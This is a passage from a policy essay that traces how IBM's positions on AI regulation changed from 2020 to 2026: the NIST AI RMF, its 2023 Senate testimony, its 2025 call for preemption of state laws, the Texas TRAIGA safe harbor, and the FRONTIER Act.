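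This is the best evidence for the common description, because IBM wanted standards in place of a new rule, though only for testing. IBM also said that anything discrimination law prohibits should remain illegal when a company uses AI to do it. A lender that unlawfully rejected Black applicants would still break the law, however it had tested its software. But IBM did not specify which claims the safe harbor would cover. If the safe harbor covered discrimination claims, a certified lender might avoid some of the liability that IBM said should remain.

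### The request to Congress in 2023

NIST published the AI RMF three years after that paper, and IBM endorsed it at once. Less than four months later, Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, asked Congress for binding rules and did not mention NIST.

She wanted Congress to require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI in certain uses. Developers would have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. For higher-risk uses, companies would have to assess the system's effects on the public, including its performance in tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. She also said companies must have, "or be required to have", strong internal governance.

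Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which someone can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. Desks and airplanes have different rules because people use them differently, even though the same wrench can help build both. She thought abandoning this approach when regulating generative AI would be a "serious error", and she rejected a six-month pause in development.

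IBM endorsed the AI RMF in January and asked for legislation at a Senate hearing on AI rules in May, where it did not propose that the framework replace federal law. This suggests that IBM saw the framework as guidance for companies to follow until Congress acts, though it never described the framework as temporary. The rules Montgomery wanted were fairly light. She did not propose a penalty or an outside check on the assessments, so companies would largely vouch for themselves.

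### The "permissive regulatory regime" of 2025

On February 28, 2025, Montgomery signed IBM's response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the company recommended "a permissive regulatory regime." Its requests had changed in several ways:

| Subject | 2020 paper | 2023 testimony | 2025 response |
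|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure required, depending on the use | Required for certain uses | A possible requirement |
| Risk or impact assessments | Expected of all companies, in detail for high-risk uses | Required for higher-risk uses | Voluntary |
| Compulsory audits by third parties | Not proposed | Not proposed | Opposed |
| NIST's role | Help develop standards | Not mentioned | Promote the AI RMF and similar standards |
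| State AI laws | Not discussed | Not discussed | Federal law should override them |

In 2023 IBM wanted the law to require impact assessments, but in 2025 it listed "voluntary impact assessments" among the controls that regulation could include. It also softened its position on disclosure. It still mentioned disclosure requirements, but in its final recommendations it suggested only "incentivizing" companies to document where their training data came from.

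IBM still wanted binding law, which can prohibit uses of AI in a way that a voluntary standard can't. It asked the administration to work with Congress on a federal AI bill, and suggested defining high-risk and prohibited uses and giving developers and deployers different obligations. IBM also left open the possibility of new rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, but thought untested rules were too risky to try.

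The response doesn't show whether IBM had changed its mind or was adapting its requests to a new administration. IBM's other material is not entirely consistent with the response. On its *Government and Regulatory Affairs* page, which was still online in August 2026 but seems to date from 2024, IBM calls for "comprehensive regulations" on privacy and bias and for regular audits of algorithms. IBM doesn't say there who should perform the audits, so the two positions are compatible if companies can audit themselves.

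IBM discussed the AI RMF as a matter of diplomacy and left it out of its recommendations for American legislation. It credited the framework with influencing allies "to embrace more pro-innovation governance approaches to AI," and wanted the government to keep using it for that purpose. IBM apparently hoped that a voluntary American framework would draw other governments away from stricter rules, so it came closer to proposing the AI RMF as a substitute for law abroad than at home.

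### Overriding state laws

Preemption was IBM's most urgent legislative request in 2025. IBM warned that many state bills were "poised to wreak havoc" on the American AI industry because they used different definitions and imposed conflicting obligations. A company that sells one hiring tool nationwide might have to classify, test and document it differently in each state. The concern is reasonable given the number of bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supports preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

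How much people lose through preemption depends on what Congress replaces the state laws with. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In an October interview with Axios, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna said that IBM had advocated federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" the effort had failed.

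When the interviewers asked which AI regulations the federal government should impose, Krishna did not name any. He said prosecutors could already use mail fraud and consumer protection laws against people who deliberately misuse AI. His answer differs greatly from Montgomery's testimony. Mail fraud law may apply to someone who uses a chatbot to defraud people, but it doesn't require an honest lender to check its software for bias. Krishna's answer supports part of the common description, since he seemed content without new federal rules, but he relied on existing law and did not mention NIST standards.

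On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The proposal created no immediate obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), but IBM welcomed it, saying "The federal government has cleared the runway." Before Congress had acted, IBM told businesses that had been waiting for direction to build their own AI governance and invest with confidence.

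In May, Krishna returned to existing law, arguing that rules for banking, health care and telecommunications already apply to AI in those industries, according to PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026). This argument is consistent with regulating uses of AI, and it explains how IBM can support federal legislation while asking for few new duties. It works less well for uses that fall between industries or harms that existing laws do not cover. IBM acknowledged such gaps in 2025, when it suggested narrow rules to fill them.

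### How a safe harbor works in Texas

Texas has enacted a safe harbor somewhat like the one IBM proposed in 2020. It is part of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*.

Suppose a property company follows the AI RMF and uses AI to screen people who want to rent its apartments. A branch manager sets the software to reject applicants from certain countries. Texas forbids deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully by national origin, so the company has probably broken the law. If the software had rejected more foreign-born applicants by accident, that alone would not prove a violation.

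A rejected applicant complains to the state attorney general, the only one who can sue under the act. Investigators may demand the measurements the company uses to evaluate the software and a description of how the company monitors it. Records the company kept under the AI RMF would help it answer.

If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to correct it. The company avoids a lawsuit if it fixes the software, documents the repair and changes its policies to prevent another violation, even if it has not followed any NIST guidance.

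If the company misses the deadline and the attorney general sues, the company has a defense if it discovered the violation itself and "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The AI RMF would almost certainly count. A company that follows it is therefore not liable if its compliance staff found the manager's setting in an internal review, but it can't use this defense if the state's investigators found the setting first.

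The company could also escape liability without a framework if it found the violation through its own testing or someone's feedback. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* gives the same reading. NIST's guidance therefore matters only when a company relies on an internal review.

Without a defense, the company would owe $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected. If the violation continued, the company would owe another $2,000 to $40,000 a day, or $60,000 to $1.2 million over 30 days.

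A court might have to decide what substantial compliance means, since the AI RMF sets no thresholds. IBM's 2020 proposal would have made compliance easier to judge by tying protection to certification.

In other ways the act resembles precision regulation. It regulates uses of AI rather than the power of the models, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out. But it leaves out most of the duties that IBM had wanted alongside a safe harbor. Only government agencies and health care providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and companies do not have to assess a system's impact.

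In a statement filed with the signed *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott said he would instruct agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement. Congress had not displaced the act by late November 2026, but a broad preemption law of the kind IBM wants could end one of the few state laws that reward companies for following NIST.

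### The case for and against voluntary standards

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Montgomery in 2023, told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'trust us.'" He was criticizing self-regulation in general, but the objection applies to the AI RMF, which nobody enforces. Montgomery answered that if businesses behave irresponsibly, customers "will vote with their wallets." That is plausible for a bank that can switch from IBM to another software supplier, but it does little for a loan applicant rejected by the bank's software, who did not choose the software and may not know that the bank used it.

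Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary standards. A statute that fixed one fairness test for every system would suit some uses badly and could soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organization Fathom, made a similar point in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published for a federal AI bill. He said AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. But he proposed a market of independent verifiers accountable for what happens in practice. Flexibility is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but it doesn't justify IBM's opposition to compulsory third-party audits, because auditors can update their methods too.

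Another weakness is industry's influence on the text. IBM itself describes the standards it wants as "industry-driven," and companies can afford to send specialists to more meetings than most charities can. The counterargument is that NIST needs people who know how companies build and sell AI. IBM's letters on the AI RMF support both sides, since IBM offered a useful clarification of risk but also asked NIST to leave out risks to society, which NIST refused to do. A safe harbor makes industry influence a greater concern, because a company has more reason to press for a document that is easy to satisfy once that document helps decide whether the company is liable.

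A third problem is that a new administration can change NIST's priorities without asking Congress. Genevieve Smith, for example, describes NIST removing "AI fairness" from the consortium's agreement in 2025. Such changes can also affect state law. Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, so rewriting the profile would change part of the Texas defense without a vote in Texas.

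The same freedom lets NIST respond quickly. It published the Generative AI Profile about nine months after President Biden ordered it, while Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by May 2026. But NIST's revision of the AI RMF has been slow. Congress could reduce the political risk by putting the basic duties in a statute and leaving NIST to update the methods. Combining IBM's 2020 and 2023 proposals would produce something close to this.

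### Regulating uses while testing models

IBM's view that the law should focus on uses is compatible with its membership in a consortium that NIST founded partly to test what models can do, because testing a model does not regulate it. In Montgomery's comparison, an airplane builder still needs to know how much force a wrench can take. A bank likewise needs to know how often a model makes mistakes before deciding whether to use it for loans. Montgomery wanted developers to disclose how their models perform, and in 2020 IBM had asked governments to support testbeds where outside groups could help evaluate AI for accuracy, fairness and security.

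Rules about use are harder to rely on when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They allow that person to be punished, but probably won't deter someone who already intends mass murder. A test before release could reveal the danger in time, but that helps only if the developer or the government is prepared to delay the model or restrict access to it, which would mean controlling the technology itself.

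In its 2025 response, IBM opposed restrictions on publishing model weights, the numerical settings needed to run a model, and said there was little evidence that open access to them increased risk. It cited a March 2024 report from RAND, a research organization, which found that leading models gave would-be biological attackers no advantage over a web search. The report was weak support for a lasting policy even then, because it covered only the models of that time, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Published weights are also hard to recall if later tests reveal a danger.

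Krishna has since accepted some government scrutiny of models. In the May 2026 interview, he said national-security reviews would serve everybody well if officials decided "within a few days or a few weeks," but warned against a "bloated bureaucracy." Soon afterward, President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as ArcaMax reported. On June 2, Krishna (2026) applauded the administration's order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*. Supporting quick, voluntary reviews does not commit IBM to letting the government block a model that fails one.

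In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set binding rules for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how the models are used. These developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and the largest would also have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. Trahan's office did not quote IBM among the bill's supporters that month, but this doesn't show that IBM opposes it.

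The bill would also give IBM little of the preemption it wants. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it would not standardize state rules on how employers or lenders use AI. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which would preserve state laws that are more protective.

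Senate negotiators have considered a draft bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. To get preemption from that bill, IBM would have to accept regulation of the technology itself, which it has opposed since 2020.
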